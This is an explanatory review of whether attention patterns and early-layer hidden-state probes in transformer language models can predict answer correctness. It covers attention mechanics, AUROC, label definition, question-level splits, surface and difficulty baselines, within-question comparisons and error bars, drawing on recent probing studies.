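# Attention Patterns and Early-Layer Probes as Signals of Reasoning and Answer Quality in Language Models

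## What can be read from a transformer while it answers

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Producing each token takes many arithmetic operations, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record the intermediate results. Researchers have tried to use these records to check answer quality. If some pattern inside the model tends to accompany wrong answers or faulty reasoning, a small program could flag doubtful answers without a reference solution or a second model to reread the text. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usable records into three groups: attention weights, which measure how much each token drew on the others; the vectors that each layer computes; and the output scores from which the model picks its next token. Output scores are easy to collect, so a predictor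 that uses attention or layer vectors is worth using only if it outperforms one that uses output scores.

### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are variants of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most chat models use its decoder-only form, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact account of this form.

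The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers (512 in the 2017 model). The vector then passes through $L$ layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The token's hidden state at a given layer, also known as the residual stream, is the vector after that layer.

A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of $H$ heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Take the token at position $i$. A head multiplies the token's hidden state by one matrix to get a query vector $q_i$. It multiplies the hidden state of every token up to and including $i$ by two further matrices, which gives a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well the two match. The head divides it by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of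 the key, because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large products would leave the network with almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ to get its output vector, $o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j W_O$.

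The layer adds the output vectors of all its heads to the token's hidden state. The feed-forward block then takes the new vector, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back. Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, the whole update is

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

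apart from a rescaling step that modern models apply before each block. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers process it within one position (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). A hidden state late in a text therefore holds much more than information about its own word, because attention heads have carried information there from earlier tokens.

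Depth means position in the stack of layers, counted from the input. The decoder of the 2017 translation model had 6 layers with 8 heads each. Llama-2-7B, a small open model often used in this literature, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. For a text of 1,000 tokens, these heads produce about half a billion attention weights. Nobody feeds all of them to a classifier, so studies nearly always summarize the weights first, and a failure may come from the choice of summary rather than the weights themselves.

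### Probes and AUROC

Hidden states are usually left as vectors and handed to a probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines probes as small classifiers that researchers train on the frozen internal activations of a larger model. "Frozen" means that the large model does not change; only the probe learns. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds everything up and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

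$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For a model whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, such a probe has 2,049 numbers to learn. The researcher collects hidden states from many answers, labels each one (for example, "correct" or "incorrect"), fits $w$ and $b$ on some of them and tests the probe on the rest. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this separately for every layer, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, to get a curve showing how well the label can be read at each depth. The paper also notes that a probe tests whether information is present in the hidden states, whether or not the model uses it.

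At each layer, a transformer has one hidden state for every token in the answer. A linear probe takes a single vector, so the researcher has to pick one token's hidden state, often the last, or average over all of them.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes it as the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. If a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

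AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five numbers in the example would leave it at 0.83. It is also harder to inflate than accuracy when most answers are good. The model Kirin studied gets about 95% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K right. A predictor that calls every answer correct would have about 95% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5, because it ties every pair and a tie counts as half.

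### Four meanings of "attention"

Papers on this subject use "attention" to mean four different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ above show which tokens a head took information from and in what proportions. Researchers summarize them with measures such as the entropy of a token's weights (low when a few tokens receive most of the weight, high when it is spread over many) or the share of weight that falls on some part of the text.

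Raw query-key scores are the dot products before the softmax. A score depends only on the two tokens it compares, whereas a weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. If a fourth token with a scaled score of 2 joined the three in the example above, the weight on the first would drop from 0.67 to 0.40 even though its score stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues note this dependence as a limit of their method, which explains a head's scores but does not directly explain the resulting weights. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) build a validity test on the raw scores. They give the model some premises, a statement and a candidate answer, "true" or "false", and take the dot product between the query of the answer token and the key of the token that ends the statement. They leave out positional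 encoding, which would make the score also depend on where the two tokens are in the text.

Quantities that come from attention weights or query-key scores count as attention features here. The other two objects do not, although their names suggest they would.

A head's output vector is the weighted mixture of values that the head adds to the hidden state. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trains one linear probe per head on these vectors, read at the last token of a question and its answer, to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but a significant share did well. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) uses the same kind of probe to find heads whose output tracks whether an answer is true to a given context. Head outputs belong with hidden states, so neither result is evidence about attention patterns. Two answers can produce identical attention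 weights in a head but quite different outputs, because the values differ, and a probe on the output can rely entirely on that difference.

An attention probe is a probe with a pooling rule of its own. Instead of averaging hidden states evenly over the text, it learns which positions to count. In its simplest form, with $q$ and $v$ now standing for two vectors that belong to the probe, it computes

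$$f = \frac{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot h_j)\,(v \cdot h_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot h_j)}$$

The version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) passes the hidden states through a small network, then uses several such pairs of vectors. The formula resembles that of an attention head, but it does not use the model's own attention weights.

Pooling across positions can make a probe much more accurate. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, would eventually choose on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At the best layer, an attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy, averaged over positions in the text. A linear probe that read one position at a time reached 31.85%, hardly above the 28.24% of a probe with random labels. They explain that the model does not keep a copy of its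 choice at every token, so a probe has to gather it from the few places where it appears. These probes read hidden states, so the result does not show whether DeepSeek-R1's attention weights carry anything useful.

### Two meanings of "early"

An early layer is in roughly the first third of the network, which in Llama-2-7B means the first ten or so of 32 layers. An early prefix is the first part of the text that the model generates. The layer and the token position can be chosen independently, so one can, for example, read the last layer at the first token.

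In titles and abstracts, "early" often means early in the text rather than in the network's layers, and the following results are not evidence that an early layer is enough. Boppana and colleagues' probes could identify DeepSeek-R1's eventual choice well above chance before the model began to reason, but only from about layer 20 upward in a network of some 60 layers, with a sharp change at that depth. Results for GPT-OSS, the other large model in their study, were less clear-cut, as probes worked best in the upper two thirds of the network but also had some success in the first few layers. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probes for the final answer at the first five tokens of reasoning and finds the best results between the middle of the network and its end, so its analysis concentrates on layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 21 of 28 in another. Kirin predicts correctness from the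 first 48 tokens, using hidden states from layers 24, 36 and 47 of a 48-layer network.

A reliable prediction from an early prefix also lets the operator stop a bad answer before the model generates the rest. A prediction from an early layer saves much less computation in ordinary use, because the model must still run all its layers to produce the next token. It is mostly of scientific interest, apart from any savings from storing and reading one shallow layer instead of many.

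### What the predictor is supposed to predict

"Good answer" can mean several things, and a predictor of one may be useless for another. Final correctness is the easiest to label, since it only requires comparing the model's answer with a reference. Step validity means that the reasoning holds at each step. A solution can reach the correct answer despite an invalid step. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. In 130 solutions the answer was correct and the reasoning had no errors, in 83 the answer was wrong, and in 24 the answer was correct although the reasoning contained an error.

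With only 24 such cases, a predictor's accuracy can be misleading. Calling the reasoning sound whenever the final answer was right would match Yeadon and colleagues' labels on 213 of 237 solutions, or 90%. A probe that has learned only final correctness can therefore look like an excellent judge of reasoning, and only correct answers with flawed reasoning can expose the problem.

A summary can be faithful to its source without being factually accurate, since it may repeat the article's mistakes. It can also add a true fact that the article never mentions. Wang and colleagues tested the same features on news summaries, labeled for consistency with the article, and on HaluEval, a benchmark labeled for factual accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, a classifier that used the share of attention going to earlier tokens was right 83% of the time on the summaries and 75% on HaluEval. A classifier that used the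 last layer's hidden state was right 74% and 76% of the time, so attention was better only on the summaries. The two datasets also differ in length and task, so the change of label may not fully explain the different results.

Some studies test whether a model is reasoning or merely recalling. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) used matched prompts in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. One prompt asks for the capital of France; its partner states that Paris is the capital and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. They conclude that early and middle layers mainly serve recall and deeper layers mainly serve reasoning. The evidence is weak because the study used only 60 prompts and its list of consistently specialised layers fits the conclusion badly. Two of the three layers listed as favouring reasoning are layers 1 and 2 of a 28-layer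 model, while layers as high as 19 and 25 favour recall.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) takes the average hidden state at the last token of reasoning questions, subtracts the average for recall questions, and treats the difference as a direction that separates the two modes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) assumes that one direction can separate them and examines whether that direction stays the same after further training. Either way, the mode does not measure answer quality, because a model can recall a right answer or reason its way to a wrong one.

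Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts which answer the model will choose, and a prediction counts as correct even when the chosen answer is wrong. Its score of 87.98% therefore does not measure how well one could tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Two expectations

Good reasoning may produce organised attention patterns. A sound step in a proof uses particular premises, and a transformer retrieves earlier material through attention, so attention in a sound proof might show more clearly which premises each step used. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) treats attention weights as links between tokens in a graph and proposes that valid proofs should give smooth, well-connected graphs and invalid ones irregular graphs. Some descriptive evidence makes the idea plausible. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found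 middle-layer heads whose attention moves through the written reasoning, roughly in order, as the model composes its answer. The paper adds that strong attention to a token does not guarantee that the answer depends on it, a point researchers have long disputed.

The rival expectation is that quality is easier to read from hidden states, perhaps even in early layers, because hidden states contain the information itself, while attention weights show where it came from. Earlier results also favour hidden states. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work in which a linear probe on the hidden state right after the question predicted above chance whether the model would answer trivia questions correctly. Correctness was harder to predict in mathematics.

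This second view has some mathematical support. A layer computes its attention weights from the hidden states of the layer below, using fixed matrices, so those hidden states, taken over all positions, already contain any information the weights carry about an answer. Attention features can still outperform linear probes in practice because they make some of that information easier to read. A linear probe on one position, or on an average over positions, may miss a relation between tokens that a single attention weight shows directly.

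It is less clear how much a probe can read from early layers. A hidden state at layer 8 reflects only eight layers of computation, so if the model settles on an answer at layer 25, a probe at layer 8 cannot read that decision as the model makes it. At a late token, however, even the lowest layers have access to the question and the text the model has already written, including its hesitations, its length and perhaps its stated conclusion. An early-layer probe may therefore succeed by recognising which questions are hard.

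## Labels, splits and baselines for a fair test

A predictor can reach a high AUROC without measuring answer quality. Its score may instead reflect answer length, question difficulty, the source dataset or labeling errors. To rule these out, the researcher first defines the label, splits the data by question, builds surface baselines and adds question difficulty to them. The researcher then compares answers to the same question, compares the predictor with a model given only the text, and computes error bars over questions. The same steps apply to attention features and probes.

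Few studies take all of these steps, but the November 2026 version of Kirin's study of a looped model does, and it also documents the errors in earlier versions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers in four passes, called loops, for each token. The main test uses Horizon Logic, a set of synthetic puzzles that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question and averaged the hidden states over the tokens read, at three layers in each of the four loops. Kirin then trained a logistic-regression probe on a compressed version of the resulting 24,576 numbers.

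### Defining the label

Whether an answer is labelled correct depends on the token limit, the parser that finds the answer and the grader that matches it to the reference. Any of these can cause a right answer to be labelled incorrect. Kirin's first test on GSM8K allowed 224 new tokens. When Kirin reran that procedure on 600 other problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the parser could read were correct. The original procedure had wrongly marked 747 of 2,400 answers as incorrect. A probe trained on such labels largely learns to predict which solutions are long.

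What an "incorrect" label means under a given token limit can depend on the model. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small models fresh attempts at maths problems with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, leaving out problems that a model solved almost at once. As the budget grew, the share that Ministral-3 3B solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed between 10% and 12%. An "incorrect" label at the smallest budget therefore mostly means that Ministral had not finished, whereas for Gemma it mostly means that the model could not solve the problem even with 8,192 tokens.

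Budgets also distort labels for parts of a solution. A common way to judge partial reasoning is to cut it after $t$ tokens, let the model continue several times with a budget of $B$ more, and count how often it succeeds. A sudden rise looks like a breakthrough, but it may only mean that the remaining work now fits into $B$ tokens. Bulut therefore subtracted the success rate of fresh attempts with the same total budget:

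$$\text{adv}(t) = \hat{p}(t; B) - \hat{R}(t + B)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the success rate of the continuations and $\hat{R}$ is that of the fresh attempts. Only 1 of 178 model-problem pairs had a partial solution whose continuations succeeded at least 75% of the time, beat the success rate of fresh attempts by at least 50 percentage points, and were for a problem that a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens did not solve. Partial solutions still helped save tokens. In all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, continuing worked better than starting again.

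Even accurate labels of final correctness mix different failures. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used repeated continuations to sort wrong solutions into three kinds: those with almost no chance of success from the start, those that could still have reached the right answer at every point checked, and those that were recoverable until one step, after which at most about 10% of continuations succeeded. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe that predicts final correctness was worst at catching the first and third kinds. It gave 80% of the first kind and 81% of the third at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of the second.

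Subhnil and colleagues also found that their grader had rejected correct answers that said "true" where the reference said "yes", but fixing this changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004. Formal proofs also have labelling problems, and *Geometry of Reason* had to relabel some of its Lean proofs.

Finally, the probe's input should not already contain the answer. Kirin's older test cut each logic answer just before the final-answer line. An audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe could succeed by checking a stated answer instead of predicting one. On GSM8K, the cut moved to an earlier point if the reference number appeared before it, so the text's length depended on the label.

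The newer test uses exactly 48 generated tokens from each answer and drops answers that have already stated a conclusion by then. Kirin chose this length without looking at the labels. It is the longest length at which at least 75% of training answers had not yet stated a conclusion.

### Splitting by question

All answers to one question should be on the same side of the split. If three of them are in the training set and a fourth is in the test set, a probe can use features of the question to predict its usual outcome. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sampled 128 reasoning traces for each of 1,200 questions, then assigned whole questions to training (600), validation (300) and testing (300). *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used only the first attempt at each of 444 programming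 tasks. That also prevents leakage, but it rules out comparing two answers to the same task.

Kirin's earlier work built several training rows from each source item and split the rows at random, so near-duplicates of test rows ended up in training. A later version still had 195 maths items with clashing identifiers on both sides of the split. Its probe for ranking candidate answers picked a best candidate 66.9% of the time on that split and 62.7% of the time on a split without those items.

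Another error affected probes that compare two candidates. Kirin had trained one on pairs in random order but always put the better candidate first in testing, so any preference for the first position raised test accuracy. The corrected probe scores a pair as $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$, with no constant term. Swapping the candidates flips the sign of the score, so position cannot raise accuracy.

Splitting by question does not help if each label comes from a different dataset. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to require deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) respectively. It trained linear probes to identify the "reasoning mode" from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy was near chance in early layers and reached 100%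 at layer 32 of 40.

A probe that predicted the benchmark also reached 100%, because the benchmark and mode labels matched one to one. The benchmarks differed in vocabulary, style and number of answer options. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to subtract from each hidden state whatever they could predict from the benchmark, number of options and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, when chance was 33.3%, and they concluded that the probe had been detecting task format.

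The subtraction proves less than it seems to, because removing everything that differs on average between benchmarks also removes everything that differs between modes, including any real trace of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not try the milder test of removing only length and number of options. Their 100% accuracy is still not evidence of reasoning modes. Layer curves call for similar caution, since accuracy that rises with depth can come from format alone. A study of answer quality would have the same flaw if most of its good answers came from one benchmark and most of its bad ones from another.

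### Surface baselines

The predictors that need the least compute use answer length, token log-probabilities and simple counts of words or phrases, and they can be strong. Subhnil and colleagues sampled 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their text baseline used eleven features, such as the frequency of checks and retractions in the solution and the position of the final answer. It reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, while a hidden-state probe reached 0.81 for both models.

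The probe's lead was statistically clear, but smaller than the 0.05 minimum set in advance for saying that a probe uses information in the hidden states. Regressing five surface and difficulty variables out of the probe's scores lowered its AUROC to 0.73 and 0.72. The baseline used decision trees, which did better than a logistic regression on the same eleven features. The weaker baseline would have made the probe's lead look larger.

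A simple rule can also match a probe at finding errors. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find the step that made a solution unrecoverable. For the smaller model, the probe's prediction was within two steps of the correct step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always chose the same relative position in the solution.

A baseline should learn from data whether high values of each feature predict correct or wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights. A high log-probability for the answer predicted that it was correct with reasoning off, but could predict that it was wrong with reasoning on.

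In Kirin's 48-token test, every text has the same length, so the surface baseline uses only the mean and minimum log-probability of the tokens. On the first set of fresh questions, this baseline scored 0.515, hardly better than guessing, while the probe scored 0.758. The test covered 412 held-out answers, 45 of them incorrect, and the 95% interval for the probe's advantage ran from 0.129 to 0.365. Taken alone, this would be strong evidence that hidden states contain early information about whether the reasoning is going well.

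The usual way to measure such an advantage is to fit the baseline alone, then again with the hidden states added. This can go wrong if the hidden states and surface features are compressed together. Kirin's earlier combined probe compressed thousands of hidden-state values with a handful of surface features, and in one dataset the surface features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the combined model was almost identical to the probe alone. The corrected version compresses only the hidden states and then adds the surface features.

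### Removing confidence from the target

A researcher can remove output confidence from the target before training the probe, instead of adding it to a baseline. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) does this for next-token prediction, where it measures quality by the loss, the negative log-probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The procedure has four steps.

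1. For each token $i$, record the loss $\ell_i$, the probability $p_i$ of the model's top choice and the length $\lVert h_i \rVert$ of the hidden-state vector at the layer in question.
2. On training data, fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the other two: $\hat{\ell}_i = \alpha + \beta p_i + \gamma \lVert h_i \rVert$.
3. Label the token 1 if $\ell_i > \hat{\ell}_i$ and 0 otherwise, using the same coefficients for the test data.
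4. Train a linear probe on these labels, then measure the rank correlation between its score and the loss while holding $p_i$ and $\lVert h_i \rVert$ constant.

A token gets the label 1 when the model does worse than its confidence suggests. A probe that only recovers the confidence from the hidden state is therefore almost no help in predicting the label.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the control reduced the correlation between a probe's score and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average (range 44% to 76%), so more than half of an ordinary probe's apparent signal was already available from the model's output.

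The choice of control also matters. Adding the entropy of the output distribution as a control reduced the GPT-2 figure further, to 0.211. Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer and controlled for its predictions too. About half of the remaining correlation at layer 8 of 12 survived, at 0.140. That remainder is information that was easier to read from the middle layer than from the last.

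These numbers are for single tokens, and a model can predict tokens well while reasoning badly. The method could also work for whole answers, with correctness as the label instead of loss, but each answer would then provide only one label, whereas a text of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000.

### Adding question difficulty

Suppose a test set has 100 easy questions, which the model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it answers correctly 30% of the time. The model answers each question once, and a score based only on question difficulty gives 1 to every answer to an easy question and 0 to every answer to a hard one.

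There are 120 correct answers (90 easy, 30 hard) and 80 incorrect ones (10 easy, 70 hard), which makes 9,600 pairs. The score ranks the correct answer higher in the 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs that set an easy correct answer against a hard incorrect one. It ranks it lower in 30 × 10 = 300 pairs and ties in the other 3,000. With ties counted as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{6{,}300 + 0.5 \times 3{,}000}{9{,}600} \approx 0.81$$

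Two answers to the same question always get the same score, so the AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5.

Bulut gives the general relation. If $\lambda$ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

With one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero, and more answers per question raise it only slightly. In the example, ten answers to each question would give 960,000 pairs, but only 3,000 of them, or 0.3%, would pair two answers to the same question, so a pooled AUROC would still almost entirely compare answers to different questions.

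Real data show the same pattern as the example. Bulut scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses neither the solution nor the problem's wording, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.873. Published probes of reasoning models have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Bulut's score reached 0.917 for another model.

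*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes on hidden states could predict both human difficulty ratings and the model's success rate before the model had written anything. The probes predicted both better than baselines that used the question's words or length.

A fair baseline therefore includes information about the question. In a test that Bulut fixed in advance, the baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, and counts of characters, words and mathematical symbols. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measures from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and hidden-state movement, raised this to 0.85, with an interval for the gain of −0.054 to +0.167. The experiment found no clear benefit, but with only 33 runs in the test set, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

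Kirin ran a similar check on 1,164 new logic questions that required longer proofs. A probe on the hidden states again scored much higher than log-probabilities alone, 0.683 to 0.530. Kirin then added six properties of each question to the baseline: prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. This raised the baseline to 0.681, almost the same as the probe. Combining the probe with this baseline gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

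Most of the advantage disappeared, although the new test also combined the features differently, which may account for part of the change. The baseline was also generous because it used the correct option, which nobody knows for a new question. Simple facts about a question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did, but we cannot tell from this result how much of the probe's score comes from difficulty.

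### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. This requires several answers per question, with some of each kind, which many datasets lack. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 after a fifth of the response, with separate training and test questions. But it had only three responses to each of 86 questions, and most questions were answered either always correctly or always incorrectly, so its results don't show whether the predictor distinguishes good from bad attempts at the same question.

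Bulut found a dataset large enough for the comparison, with 256 solutions to each of 128 maths problems from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A probe on the hidden states of the first four generated tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 that *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* reported for a similar probe. When Bulut applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect solutions, the AUROC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens, so the high pooled score had come from telling problems apart.

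A follow-up trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. For three problems, the probe could distinguish successful from failed solutions within four tokens, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had skipped most of the reasoning.

Kirin's within-question result is more positive. On the second set of logic questions, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline with question features did so in 52%. The first 48 tokens therefore contain information that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, apparently because bad attempts reach a conclusion sooner. Across all 237 pairs from these questions, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first in 78%. The probe was right on 76% of the pairs where the incorrect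 answer concluded first and on 52% of the rest.

The signal did not clearly carry over to GSM8K or to a sister model. The probe was right on 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on the sister model with the same logic questions, and both intervals included chance.

The two studies agree more than their headline numbers suggest. Neither found a reliable general signal in maths, and where Bulut and Kirin did find a signal, it mostly accompanied rushed answers. Other methods do find differences between attempts. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes how Iwase and colleagues cut reasoning traces short and had the model complete them again. Correct traces led back to their original answers more often than wrong ones, with within-problem AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.80 across 20 model-benchmark combinations. This method generates new text and does not read attention weights or hidden states.

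### A reader that sees only the text

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a good enough text classifier could in principle extract everything that a probe extracts from the hidden states. Probes are useful if they do this with less compute or more reliably. To test this, a researcher trains a separate text classifier on exactly the tokens that the probe covers.

The simplest text-only baseline uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that appear in few texts. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared this kind of baseline with a probe on the first step of reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.787, and the baseline's was 0.197 lower. The paper concludes too much when it treats this gap as a measure of information that is in the hidden states but absent from the text. Word counts miss most of a text's meaning, and the test had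 only 89 examples.

In Kirin's results, the probe's advantage over text classifiers depends on which classifier is used. On the first set of questions, the probe scored 0.758 and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, an older language model built for classifying text, scored 0.770. TF-IDF scored 0.641 and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.552, so a comparison with only those two would have suggested that the hidden states held information the text did not. On the second set, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683. On the within-question pairs, DeBERTa was right 72% of the time, the probe 74% and TF-IDF 75%.

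However, when Kirin relabelled the first set by the first final answer in each text instead of the last, the DeBERTa text reader fell to 0.523 while the probe reached 0.777. That version had only 29 incorrect held-out answers. On the larger second set, which used these better labels from the start, the text reader did as well as the probe.

### Error bars over questions

Four answers to the same question are correlated, because they share whatever makes the question easy or confusing. Treating them as independent makes error bars too narrow. A bootstrap over questions corrects for this. It draws questions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test set, takes all the answers to each one, and recomputes the AUROC. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. To compare two predictors, the bootstrap scores both on the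 same draws and records the difference in AUROC.

The number of wrong answers often limits precision. Kirin required at least 30 incorrect held-out answers before running a test. A repeat of the GSM8K experiment on 600 problems produced only 21, so Kirin moved to 2,000 problems and got 85. Even then, the interval for the gain over the baseline ran from −0.039 to 0.156.

The bootstrap misses some sources of variation. Kirin's gain of 0.053 over the difficulty baseline depended on how the software grouped questions when tuning the probe, which in turn depended on how the computer broke ties. Across 31 random tie-breaks, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. The size of the gain was therefore stable, but its statistical significance depended on the tie-break.

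### Shuffled labels and an early layer

A last check is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels, which shows how well it can score when there is nothing to learn. When Carmichael's GPT-2 probe was retrained this way, its correlation after controlling for confidence fell from 0.292 to 0.014.

This check matters for Kirin's evidence on early layers, which comes from a different task. The ranking probe had to pick the best of several finished answers in 600 held-out groups from five fields, including maths, coding and logic. With hidden states from layer 8 on the first loop, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 28% for a random choice. With shuffled labels it was still right 35% of the time, for reasons Kirin could not identify, so the real advantage may be only about 6 percentage points.

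Probe accuracy at layer 8 rose to 56% on the second loop and 63% on the third, which was as good as the last layers of the network. These higher figures are weak evidence about early layers in an ordinary transformer, because by layer 8 of the third loop the hidden state has passed through 104 layers. Only the first loop is comparable, and later layers did little better there, with 43% at layer 16 and 42% at layer 24. A probe can also read the signal in a model without loops. In MiniCPM-2B, a standard 40-layer transformer, a probe on layers 24 and 36 was right 54% of the time on a larger version of the task, where Ouro-RLTT reached 63%.

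In coding and maths, many of the wrong candidates were deliberately corrupted versions of correct answers. Even the small advantage at layer 8 may therefore come partly from traces of the corruption.

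## Measuring where attention goes

An attention feature condenses a large table of weights into a few numbers. Each head produces one table, with a row for every token and a column for every token it can attend to. Entropy measures how widely the weight in a row spreads, while the lookback ratio and the centroid measure where it falls. A query-key score measures how strongly one chosen token matches another. Entropy, the lookback ratio and the centroid can change with the length of the text or the wording of the prompt even if the reasoning is no better or worse, so researchers have to rule out these causes before concluding that a feature detects good answers.

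### Entropy and its ceiling

For token $i$ in one head, the entropy of the attention weights is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 when a single token receives all the weight. It reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when $N$ tokens receive $1/N$ each. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, out of a possible 1.10 for three tokens.

The maximum entropy is 4.6 nats for 100 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. A head that spreads its weight evenly therefore has higher entropy late in a text than early in it, and higher average entropy for a long answer than for a short one. If a model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones, entropy can separate them without measuring anything about the reasoning.

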